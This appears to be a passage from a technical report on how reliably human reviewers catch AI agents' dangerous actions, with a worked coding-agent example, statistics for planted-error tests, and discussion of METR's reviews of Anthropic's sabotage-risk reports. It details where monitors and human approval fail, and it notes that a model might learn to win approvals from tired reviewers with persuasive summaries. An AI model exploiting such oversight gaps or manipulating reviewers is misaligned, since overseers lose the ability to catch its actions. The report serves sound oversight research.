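| Volume | More than 60 replies a day per reviewer, averaged over a week | Add reviewers, or test at the higher volume |
| Staff | More than a quarter of reviewers new since the last test | Test the new reviewers |
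| Audit | At least 10 errors in a month's sample of 500, or 23 in three months | Find the cause and recalculate the catch rate |
| Override rate | Below 2% or above 4% in a month | Audit an extra 500 accepted replies |
| Time | More than 10% of replies accepted in under five seconds | Check those replies for errors |
| Incidents | One serious error that a reviewer accepted | Trace the cause and look for similar cases |

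The audit thresholds balance false alarms against late warnings. If the error rate among accepted replies stays at 1%, a monthly sample of 500 will reach the threshold of 10 errors only about 3% of the time. If the rate doubles to 2%, the company will notice in a given month only about 54% of the time. Combining three months gives a sample of 1,500. With a threshold of 23 errors for that sample, the chance of a false alarm is still about 3%, but the chance of noticing a doubled rate is about 92%.

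An override rate can signal a change even though it can't measure the catch rate. With 10,000 replies a month and a steady override rate of 3%, the monthly total would usually fall between about 267 and 333 overrides. A total below 200 almost certainly reflects a real change rather than chance, and the extra audit can help show whether the AI or the reviewers changed.

A better model can lower the catch rate while making the service safer. Suppose a new version makes 120 errors a month instead of 247, but the errors are subtler and reviewers catch only 30% of them. The number they miss falls from 97 to 84, so customers are slightly better off, but the old claim about the catch rate is now false. The company should rewrite the argument to rely more on the model and less on the reviewers, since the next version might make more of these subtle errors.

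Watching only for new models would miss gradual changes in how people use them. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest Claude Code turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic found a smooth increase across model releases. The number of users then doubled between January and mid-February 2026, so a catch rate measured in December would have come from a different population of users.

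While a claim is open, the company should not keep relying on the old catch rate. It could keep the previous model in service, have a second person review every reply, or limit the AI to replies where an error would do little harm. It should choose one of these before a threshold is crossed, because afterwards managers will be under pressure to carry on as usual.

### Monitoring in nuclear plants and airlines

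The nuclear industry already recognizes that validation results can become outdated. In the 2004 revision of its *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model*, the NRC asks plants for a strategy to ensure that conclusions from the integrated system validation remain true. Plants have to track whether operators can still complete the actions in the safety analysis on time, with most attention to the actions that matter most for safety. They don't have to repeat the full validation periodically. Much of the evidence can come from simulator sessions that operators already attend for training.

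When performance declines, the plant should find out why and whether the cause could affect other people or equipment. The travel company should do the same. If one reviewer accepts a wrong refund amount because the screen hides the currency, the other nine are probably making the same mistake.

The NRC gives special attention to the first weeks after a control room changes, when habits from the old equipment can interfere with using the new. Similarly, if a redesigned approval screen puts the "approve" button where "reject" used to be, experienced reviewers may make more mistakes than new ones.

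Airlines also study ordinary flights through Line Operations Safety Audits, in which trained observers sit in the cockpit and record the problems the crew meets, the errors it makes and how it handles them. The observers record even harmless errors, which would never appear in an accident report. The airline keeps the observations anonymous and doesn't use them to punish pilots, so crews have less reason to hide their normal habits, though they still know someone is watching.

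An observer sitting with the developers in the coding agent example could see whether they read the prompts, which commands confuse them and when they switch on automatic approval. But a developer sees a dangerous prompt only about once in four years, so planted errors or regular tests like those in nuclear plants are better ways to test how people handle such rare failures.

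## Turning test results into a catch rate

Suppose the company with the coding agent runs its user study. The 120 developers each see two planted prompts and together catch 204 of the 240, or 85%. Like the rest of the example, these results are invented. The company had set a pass mark of 234 catches, so its developers fail the test. It still has to work out how far the true catch rate might be from 85%, and whether the rate is the same for every kind of dangerous action.

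### How many trials a claim needs

A perfect score is the simplest result to analyse. If overseers catch each failure with probability c, and the trials are independent, they catch all n failures with probability cⁿ. A group with a 90% catch rate would catch 10 out of 10 about 35% of the time, but 29 out of 29 less than 5% of the time.

Testers often accept a 5% risk of passing a group that is only just at the required level, and call this 95% confidence. It does not mean that the claim has a 95% chance of being true. To find the number of trials, they solve

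cⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(c)

For a 95% catch rate, that is 2.996/0.0513, or 58.4, so they need 59 trials. If they allow a miss or two, they need more trials for the same confidence:

| Required catch rate | Trials with no misses | Trials with one miss | Trials with two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The test that allows no misses needs the fewest trials, but good overseers often fail it. A group with a true catch rate of 99% would pass this 59-trial test only about 55% of the time. The same group would pass a test that allows two misses in 124 trials about 87% of the time.

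When people catch every failure in a test, a simple rule gives an upper limit on their miss rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. After n operations without one, the upper 95% limit on its probability is about 3/n, if n is above 30. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. By this rule, showing the 99.99% catch rate in the rewritten DeepMind claim would take about 30,000 trials without a miss.

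NASA applies the same arithmetic to people who inspect spacecraft parts for cracks. According to *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021), inspections of critical metal parts on crewed spacecraft must have a 90% chance of finding a crack of the target size, with 95% confidence. For inspections without an established record, one accepted test uses at least 29 flawed specimens, the number in the table. Inspectors also examine sound metal so that NASA can estimate their false alarm rate.

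Making 29 realistic cracks is often difficult, and the guidebook describes a method that needs fewer. It works only when an instrument's signal grows with the size of the crack, because a strong signal is better evidence than a record that the crack was found. A developer either stops a dangerous command or doesn't, so the company cannot use this method to run fewer trials.

### Why usability tests can use 15 people

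Makers of medical devices often test far fewer people. The US device regulator's guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (FDA, 2016), recommends at least 15 participants from each group of users. If nurses and patients both use an infusion pump, for example, the maker should test at least 15 of each.

Suppose all 15 nurses set the pump correctly. The lower 95% limit on their success rate is 0.05 to the power 1/15, or about 82%, so up to 18% of nurses might still get it wrong. Likewise, an AI company that tested 15 developers once each and saw 15 catches could claim only that the catch rate is at least about 82%.

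The FDA's guidance describes the test as mainly qualitative, a way to find design faults and their causes rather than to measure how often people make an error. A test with 15 participants does this quite well. If a confusing button misleads one user in ten, there is about a 79% chance that at least one of 15 participants will press it wrongly. The guidance cites a 2003 experiment by Faulkner, who drew repeated samples from 60 users of a software program. Samples of 15 users found an average of 97% of the known problems, and the worst sample found 90%.

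The FDA cautions that such results depend on how subtle the problems are and how much users differ. It revised the guidance in August 2026. According to Research Collective, a human factors firm, the three listed changes were to definitions, a section on documentation and an appendix on report structure, and none concerned sample sizes.

A company could sensibly start by testing 15 developers to find out whether its approval prompt confuses people. After fixing the prompt, it would still need the larger test to support a catch rate.

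### Two answers from one developer

The binomial formula assumes independent trials, but a developer who approves one dangerous command without reading it will probably approve the next one the same way, so the second trial adds little information. In the extreme case, a company could plant 59 commands for its most careful developer, see all of them caught, and learn nothing about the other 999 developers.

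Statisticians deal with this by calculating a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of trials per person, and ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same person. If ρ is 0, one developer's answers are as independent as answers from different developers. If ρ is 1, each person either catches every failure or misses every failure, so each person counts as one trial however many prompts they see. Dividing the total number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

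The formula comes from studies of people in groups, such as pupils in classes. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most values of ρ in that field fall between 0 and 0.2. Those values measure how similar classmates are and can't be used to predict how consistent one developer is, so the company should estimate ρ from its own results.

Suppose 90 of the 120 developers caught both planted prompts, 24 caught one and six caught neither. With an overall catch rate of 85% and unrelated answers, about 30.6 developers would have caught exactly one. The estimate of ρ is 1 − 24/30.6, or about 0.2. The design effect is then

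1 + (2 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.2

and the 240 trials are worth 240/1.2, or 200 independent ones. The standard error of the catch rate is

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 200) = 2.5 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of 85%, from about 80% to 90%. The required catch rate of 95% is well above this range, so the claim fails.

Uncertainty about ρ doesn't change this conclusion. Even if ρ were 1, the effective sample would be 120 and the interval would run from about 79% to 91%. The effect of ρ is limited because the company tested many people, each only twice. If it had given four developers 60 prompts each, a ρ of 0.2 would have produced a design effect of 12.8, and the 240 trials would have been equivalent to about 19 independent ones.

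Clustering has a larger effect on the interval for the false alarm rate, because each developer answers about 100 routine prompts. Suppose the developers wrongly refused 84 of 12,000 acceptable prompts, or 0.7%. If the answers were independent, the interval would be about 0.55% to 0.85%. But some developers refuse much more readily than others. With a ρ of only 0.05, the design effect is 5.95, the effective sample size is about 2,000, and the interval widens to between 0.3% and 1.1%. The developers would meet the second pass criterion, an observed rate of at most 1%, but their true rate could be slightly above 1%.

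### Splitting the result by type and severity

The overall figure of 85% may not describe any particular kind of failure. Suppose that before the study the company had sorted its 24 planted prompts into four types, each prompt going to ten developers:

| Type of dangerous action | Prompts | Trials | Caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes files or databases | 9 | 90 | 87 | 97% | 91% to 99% |
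| Changes every customer's record instead of one | 3 | 30 | 23 | 77% | 58% to 90% |
| Sends data to a public site | 10 | 100 | 94 | 94% | 87% to 98% |
| Gives an outside account lasting access | 2 | 20 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 17% |
| All | 24 | 240 | 204 | 85% | 80% to 90% |

Nobody caught the last type. Perhaps the command names a role that sounds harmless, and the prompt does not explain what the role permits. In that case, paying closer attention would not help, but a clearer prompt or an automatic block might. A company that saw only the 85% catch rate might instead order refresher training for everyone.

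Like any combined rate, the 85% depends on the mix of prompts. It would have been 93% without those two prompts, and about 77% with four such prompts among the 24. The range from 77% to 93% is wider than the interval of 80% to 90%, which accounts for chance differences between developers but not for the choice of prompts.

To fix this, the company needs more distinct prompts rather than more developers, even if fewer people see each prompt. Designers of educational trials face a similar choice between more classes and larger classes, and *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* notes that the number of groups typically matters more than the number of people in each.

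A catch rate also gives every miss the same weight, regardless of the harm it does. Suppose that giving an outsider lasting access does ten units of harm and every other action in the test does one. The actions in the 240 prompts could then have done 220 + 200 = 420 units of harm. The developers caught 85% of the failures but prevented only 204 units, or 49% of the harm. If the safety case treats some failures as catastrophic, those failures need a separate catch rate.

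The FAA split results this way when it tested how well 57 aircraft inspectors found hidden flaws in composite panels. It calculated detection rates separately by thickness, shape and type of flaw. In one group of panels, inspectors averaged 0.4 false alarms each on sections of constant thickness and 4.0 on complex shapes. An average of the two would poorly predict false alarms on an aircraft made mostly of either.

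To show a 95% catch rate for each of the four types separately, the company would need at least 59 trials of each, or 236 in all, with no misses. It would also have to stop using most of its trials on easy failures. According to the website of AFGROW, a program for predicting crack growth, very large cracks contribute little to an estimate of how detection depends on size, because inspectors almost always find them. Similarly, the 90 trials with deletions confirm that developers recognise an obvious deletion, but are little help in finding where recognition begins to fail.

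The company should choose the types before it sees the results. Anyone who sorts 36 misses by enough characteristics, such as time of day or programming language, will find a group that looks bad by chance. A pattern found afterwards is still worth investigating, but with a new test.

### When two checks miss the same failures

Many safety cases rely on both a person and an automatic check. If their misses are independent, multiplying the two miss rates gives the share of failures that get past both. Anthropic's study of Claude Code makes it possible to test that assumption, because paid testers and the auto mode classifier judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands. The counts published by Anthropic are enough to fill in this table:

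| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier missed 116 commands, or 11.0%, and the testers missed 910, or 86.4%. Multiplying the two rates gives 9.5%, so about 100 commands should have got past both, but 110 did.

That error is small overall but large relative to what the testers added. They caught 13.6% of all the commands, so if their catches were independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. They caught six, or about 5%, so assuming independence would overstate their contribution by a factor of about 2.6. With so few catches, the 95% interval for that 5% is wide, from about 2% to 11%, but all of it is below 13.6%.

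A weak relationship between the two checks was enough to produce this. The correlation between the testers' decisions and the classifier's was only about 0.09. A safety case should therefore avoid arguing that two checks are "nearly independent" because their correlation is low. It should use the conditional rate:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses | first misses)

For the classifier and the testers, that is 11.0% × 94.8%, or 10.4%.

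The most likely reason for the overlap is that some commands were harder for anyone to recognise. The testers had no reason to rely on the classifier, because they were answering ordinary permission prompts rather than checking its decisions. Automation bias and the prevalence effect could make even 5% an overestimate for people who work behind a filter, so a company that plans to use both should test the filter and the people together.

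### Adding a second reviewer

A company that fails its test might decide to have two people approve each command. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes the ideal case, in which people work independently. If one person finds 70% of faulty components, two find 91% and three find 97.3%. Cymek warns that people who share a task are rarely independent in practice.

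Adding a second developer might not be enough for the coding company to meet its 95% requirement. Nobody recognises the commands that give outsiders lasting access, so both developers would miss all 20 of those prompts. Even if their misses were independent within each type, they would both miss about 22 of the 240 prompts, or 9.2%. Each developer misses 15% of dangerous prompts, so if their misses were fully independent, they would both miss only 0.15 × 0.15, or 2.25%.

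Shared information can have the same effect. If the agent's explanation describes the outside account as a backup service, both reviewers may believe it. A second reviewer adds more by consulting a source the first did not have, such as a list of the company's approved accounts.

Reviewers can also rely on each other. Psychologists call it social loafing when people put less effort into a task in a team than they would alone. Cymek describes two experiments in which pairs monitoring an autopilot noticed no more of its failures than individuals did. In a study of document checking, people checking after a highly reliable first reader spent less time and missed more errors, but those checking after a less reliable reader did not.

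Cymek's own experiments used images that resembled mammograms, with rare targets. In each experiment, about 20 people worked alone and 40 worked in pairs, one after the other. When the second inspector could not see the first one's marks, neither reduced their effort, and people in pairs searched longer, found more targets and raised more false alarms than people working alone. When the second inspectors could see the marks, they searched for significantly less time than the first inspectors did, but found about as many targets and raised fewer false alarms. The pairs still found more targets than individuals did.

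A second reviewer can therefore help, but the gain could be anywhere from nothing to what the multiplication predicts. To measure this, the company can show the same planted prompts to both reviewers under the planned procedure and count how many get past both. It would have to count each pair as one overseer when calculating the sample size, so the test would take twice as much reviewer time.

### Taking error rates from nuclear tables

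Since trials with people are expensive, a company might prefer to look up an error probability. Nuclear analysts have done this for decades under the name of human reliability analysis. The best-known methods start from a basic error rate and adjust it for the circumstances:

- THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, divides a task into small steps, such as reading a gauge or turning a switch, and has tables of error probabilities for them.
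- HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, starts with a general type of task and multiplies its error rate for conditions such as unfamiliarity or a shortage of time.
- SPAR-H starts with an error rate of 1 in 100 for diagnosing a problem and 1 in 1,000 for carrying out an action, then multiplies each by eight factors, including stress, training and procedures.
- IDHEAS, a newer method from the NRC, considers how people detect, understand, decide, act and coordinate, and adds the chance that they run out of time.

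When SPAR-H is applied to the coding agent, the company's claim passes or fails depending on how the analyst describes the approval process. Judging a command counts as diagnosis, which has a basic error rate of 1 in 100, so the catch rate starts at 99%. If the analyst rates the approval screen as poor, the error rate is multiplied by 10 and the catch rate falls to 90%. If the analyst decides instead that the important problem is the lack of a written procedure, the error rate is multiplied by 50 and the catch rate falls to 50%.

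THERP's assumed miss rate for people who routinely check other people's work is about 10% with written materials and 20% without them. Anthropic's testers missed 86% of dangerous commands. An analyst who used the 20% figure for them would have underestimated their miss rate by a factor of more than four.

Researchers have compared the methods' predictions with the performance of real crews in two large studies. In the international study, whose lessons the NRC published, 14 licensed crews dealt with simulated accidents at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. Some scenarios involved a ruptured steam generator tube and others a loss of the water supply that cools the reactor. Thirteen teams of analysts, who did not know the results, predicted how likely the crews were to fail at particular actions and what would make those actions difficult. No method was clearly best, and estimates for the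 same action could differ by a factor of ten or more. Many weak predictions went wrong before the analysts assigned any numbers, because they poorly understood what the crew would face.

*The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) repeated the exercise on an American plant's simulator. This time several teams applied each method, so the study could separate the effect of the method from that of the people using it. Teams using the same method reached different probabilities, partly because they made different assumptions about the scenario and rated the same conditions differently.

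Neither study could confirm a very low error rate. Even if all 14 crews succeed at an action, the true failure rate could be as high as 19%, by the same formula that gives 18% for 15 nurses. The studies could test whether analysts had recognised the difficult actions, but not whether a failure rate was 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000.

The gap is wider for AI review, because the methods draw mainly on trained operators who respond to alarms and follow procedures. The methods' tables have no entry for a fluent explanation of a harmful command, or for a harmful approval prompt that follows 49,999 harmless ones. An analyst can apply multipliers for "poor interface" or "high workload", but no one has established that multipliers from control rooms apply to people reading an AI's output. IDHEAS has a more general model of how people think, which makes the task easier to describe, but the company would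 still need data on AI review to trust its estimate.

These methods are more useful for planning a test. Their lists of factors can help testers decide what to vary, and THERP's treatment of dependence is a good check on optimism about second reviewers. THERP raises the second reviewer's error rate according to how closely their work is tied to the first reviewer's. A normal miss rate of 15% becomes about 19% for low dependence, 27% for moderate and 58% for high. In the coding example, the second developer would miss about 61% of what the first had missed, slightly worse than THERP's figure for high dependence, even though the two never spoke.

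## Deciding how much credit the human check earns

The credit for a human check is the share of failures that the rest of the safety case may assume people will stop. Whoever approves the safety case can set the credit anywhere between zero and the figure the company claimed. After a failed test, the argument has to depend less on reviewers, but it can still give them some credit.

### What each kind of evidence can support

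The table runs from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Evidence | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stated procedure, such as an approval rule or a signature log | People have a chance to stop a failure | How often they do |
| Expert opinion, including staff surveys and tables of error rates | A rough estimate for planning a test | Whether the estimate is even close |
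| Laboratory study | What makes people catch more or fewer failures | How the real overseers do at their own work |
| Representative simulation | A catch rate, with a lower bound, for the failures and conditions tested | What happens when failures are much rarer |
| Planted errors at work, with audits of what people accepted | A catch rate in service | Kinds of failure that are too rare for audits to find and that nobody thought to plant |

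Weak evidence can be enough to reject a claim even when it could never support one. Anthropic's laboratory study of paid testers found a catch rate of only 13.6%, so a company claiming 95% would need much stronger evidence of its own. The ranking also assumes the work is equally good at each level. Ten blatant errors planted on a quiet day would be weaker evidence than a careful simulation with 240 prompts.

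Expert opinion can look firmer than it is. Anthropic reported that none of 16 staff surveyed believed Claude Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) points out that five of the 16 had first given more positive answers and changed them after Anthropic followed up. METR, which evaluates AI models, thought the follow-up might have pressured them. The survey was about the model's abilities, but a survey asking developers whether they would notice a dangerous command would have the same weakness.

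METR said it would have been less confident that the risk was very low if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is reasonable evidence about the model and its safeguards together, but it earns the reviewers no credit, because a model that proposed nothing dangerous would have the same record however careless they were.

### From the test to the workplace

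The coding company's study supports a catch rate of at least 80%. To use that figure in its safety case, the company also has to argue that the workplace resembles the study in every way that affects the catch rate. Most defeaters are reasons to doubt that resemblance.

One of them can be checked from the logs alone. If 10% of dangerous actions ran under automatic approval in normal work, the 80% would fall to 72%.

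The company drew its participants at random from the staff list, so it didn't hand-pick its best people. But the same person may review well on one task and badly on another. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that experts rely on AI too much especially when they are slightly outside their expertise, such as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in a new programming language. The company could compare catch rates in familiar and unfamiliar languages. If it has too few trials for that, it could limit the credit for the human check to languages the developer knows.

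The planted failures may have been too easy to catch. By dropping the prompts that a dozen developers did not consider dangerous, the testers may have removed dangers that even a careful developer cannot recognise. To check, testers could run the dropped commands on a disposable copy of the company's systems and put back any that do damage.

Workload varies too. Even if developers average 50 prompts a day, some teams may answer 150 a day before a release. The company should repeat the test with those teams during a busy week, or have the agent stop asking for approvals once a developer has answered a set number.

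A new model can make different mistakes, so reviewers' results with the old model may not carry over, and the test should be repeated. METR was similarly cautious about model behaviour. It would not draw strong assurance about Opus 4.6 from the behaviour of its predecessor, Opus 4.5, because the changes in scale and training might have been too large.

The new model may also explain itself more persuasively. According to Mitchell and colleagues, people take fluent writing and citations as signs of accuracy, and experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. Training could make this worse if approvals count as successes, because the model may learn to produce confident summaries that tired reviewers accept. The company could test whether the new model is more persuasive by showing the same dangerous command to two randomly assigned groups of reviewers,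 one with the old model's explanation and one with the new model's.

Finally, the company is testing its own claim. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* warns that confirmation bias and conflicting incentives can weaken developers' own safety cases. A dated plan helps, and so does keeping some of the test secret from the people who design the safeguard. When Apollo Research attacked the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode, it first gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks to learn from, then tested the improved classifier on attacks Anthropic had not seen. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. A company that redesigns its approval prompt after a failed study should likewise retest it with prompts that the designers have not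 seen.

Nobody has established how much to discount the catch rate for an unanswered defeater, and a few points may not be enough. The radiologists in the mammogram study found 88% of cancers in the laboratory and 70% in the clinic. If developers' performance fell by the same 18 points, the lower bound on their catch rate would drop from 80% to 62%, and between seven and eight dangerous actions a month would get through.

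### The decision on the coding agent

The claim fails even without a discount. The agent proposes 20 dangerous actions a month, so a catch rate of 80% lets four through, and the limit is one. Even a rate of 90%, the upper end of the interval, would let two through. The company should reject the 95% claim and choose another way to meet its limit.

The table compares five responses, assuming that the agent's real dangerous actions have the same mix of types as the 240 planted prompts. As before, all the numbers are invented except the 5% from Anthropic's study.

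| Response | Dangerous actions that get through each month | What the company has to test next |
|---|---|---|
| Give reviewers clearer prompts | 1.3, if they now catch every command that gives lasting access | Developers, with new prompts |
| Send reviewers fewer cases | At least 2, if the sorting software wrongly approves two | The software and the developers |
| Add an automated check that blocks 90% | 0.4 if developers catch 80% of the rest, 1.9 if they catch 5% | Developers, on what the check misses |
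| Stop the agent from taking the two types of action that developers miss most | 0.75 at the catch rates in the study | The restrictions, and developers on the remaining types |
| Claim no credit for reviewers | 1 or fewer, if other safeguards stop 95% | The other safeguards |

Even if clearer prompts helped developers catch all 20 commands that give an outside account lasting access, the developers would still miss 16 of the 240 planted prompts. More time would help them catch dangers they could recognise if they looked carefully, but a proper review of every prompt takes about 8,300 hours a month.

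**Developers could review fewer cases** if software approved routine commands and sent them only 50,000 prompts a month. Reviewing those properly would take about 420 hours, and a much larger share of them would be dangerous, which should weaken the prevalence effect. However, every dangerous action the software approves is a miss, and two a month would put the company over its limit even if developers never made a mistake.

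An automated check that blocks 90% of dangerous actions still lets through two a month, and developers have to catch at least half of them. The study's 80% catch rate doesn't show that they would, because it covers all kinds of dangerous prompts, whereas the check would leave the ones that are hard to recognise. In Anthropic's study, paid testers stopped only about 5% of the commands that the classifier allowed.

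The company could plant 20 commands that the check misses, each with a different developer, and require the developers to catch at least 15. If their true catch rate were only 50%, they would pass about 2% of the time. But testers would have to try about 200 commands on the check to find 20 that it misses. They would also need a new set whenever engineers improved the check, because it would then miss different commands.

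The retest should include any cases that the automated check sends back to people. Anthropic says that auto mode returns to manual approval after blocking three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The user then starts answering prompts just when the agent has repeatedly tried actions that the classifier flagged as risky.

**Restrictions.** The company could stop the agent from giving outside accounts access, and have the database refuse any update that affects more than 100 customers. That would leave about 16 dangerous actions a month, of types that developers caught 95% of the time in the study. But the lower bound for those types is about 91%, and at that rate 1.4 actions a month would get through, so the company still could not show that it meets its limit. Leaving out the worst results after seeing them may also make the rest look better than they are. Developers may also start running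 the forbidden commands themselves at the agent's suggestion, which the safety case would have to cover.

The safety case could give the human check **no credit**. Developers would still review commands, but the safety case would assume that they catch nothing, so other safeguards would have to stop 95% of dangerous actions on their own. This would make the argument simpler and more durable, because the company would not have to retest people whenever the staff or the approval screen changed. The company could still use human review where a mistake would be serious. Anthropic, for example, still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

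The company's best choice is probably to combine the last three responses. It would use software to block the two worst types of action, put an automated check in front of the rest, and claim no credit for developers until it has retested them. The check would then have to stop about 94% of the 16 remaining dangerous actions. If tests supported only 90%, developers would have to stop about 37% of what got past it, which is much easier than stopping 95% of all dangerous actions. Until the company has those results, the agent should work only on copies of the company's databases and have no way to publish anything.

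### Whether to rely on oversight at all

Some critics would object to making human oversight so central to the argument. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies on government algorithms. He argued that people cannot perform the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems. An agency can adopt a questionable algorithm because a person will check it, and then blame that person when the algorithm goes wrong.

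Gaube and colleagues accept much of this. They write that oversight can fail easily, and that bad designs create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. But they argue that oversight can work if organisations design it deliberately and judge it by how much it reduces harm. They also think it should involve more than one person approving one output, with other staff looking for patterns across many cases and changing the system. In the coding company, someone who studies the results can see that developers all approve the same type of harmful command and have the software block it.

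Green could answer that organisations have little reason to look for such patterns once a policy has let them adopt the system. He proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, an agency must justify using it, show that its proposed form of oversight works, and submit both arguments to public review. This is close to what Gaube and colleagues want, but it also specifies that an agency without the evidence may not use the system. A safety case should follow the same rule, since the burden of proof is on the developer. Claiming no credit for the human check also removes the problem of legitimacy, because a reviewer's presence no longer helps to justify the system.

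Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that people may get worse at oversight the longer they do it. They build on an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. People who oversee AI agents get less practice at the underlying work, and newcomers may never learn it. If this is right, a catch rate measured this year could overstate the share of failures people catch next year, even if the agent, the screen and the staff stay the same.

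Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise steps in a plan already under way, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. They agree that better explanations and logs would help, but not that these would solve the problem, because explanations can be wrong and a tired reviewer may not read them.

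Their case for a lasting decline is weaker than their case that current approval screens work badly. Much of the evidence for a decline comes from people's own accounts and from studies of other tasks, such as one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. The coding company needs to know whether developers catch fewer dangerous commands after months with an agent. It could find out by randomly assigning some developers to work without the agent one week in four, then testing everyone with the same planted commands after six months.

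Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotations of this kind, along with breaks, audits and planted errors. These measures can work even when a reviewer's judgement has slipped, because they don't depend on the reviewer noticing the slip. A reviewer who misses a planted error could take a break or get more training. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that managers may use the data to judge performance.

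### What the law and outside reviewers ask for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, override it, and stop the system. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act does not specify what share of failures overseers must catch. Mitchell and colleagues complain that rules like these barely address whether overseers can realistically do what is required of them at each decision.

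These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

European standards bodies fell behind schedule in supplying the technical detail, which the European Commission gave as a reason for the delay. Once the Commission lists a standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Without a listed standard for human oversight, a company has to make its own case that its overseers are effective, and a measured catch rate would be good evidence. Article 14 usually won't cover a general coding agent, but it will cover many hiring systems.

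For the most advanced models, outside reviewers have so far been more specific than the law. In March 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. It recommended that Anthropic have red teams attack its review processes, including its monitoring of Claude Code and its reviews of code before it enters a shared codebase. It also wanted the monitoring to cover close to 100% of activity instead of 10%.

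An earlier draft of Anthropic's report included a human backstop claim. Anthropic argued that if information that could misalign the model spread to hundreds of copies over a few days, some human operator would probably come across it. METR accepted this argument for the model's use inside the company but not outside it, and dropped the objection after Anthropic revised the report. Even inside the company, coming across a strange message is only the first of the six steps to catching a failure.

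Anthropic's August 2026 report lists code reviews among its "blocking interventions", along with measures such as sandboxes, which limit what a model can reach. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the report's argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

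This was a fairly light review. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, although they say it made no redactions and that their conclusions did not change. Their reasoning still matters for how much credit to give human checks. If the risk is low mainly because the models are not capable enough to do serious harm, it will rise as they improve unless the safeguards improve too. Before relying more on code review, Anthropic could have a red team submit sabotaged changes to its ordinary reviewers and publish how many the reviewers rejected.
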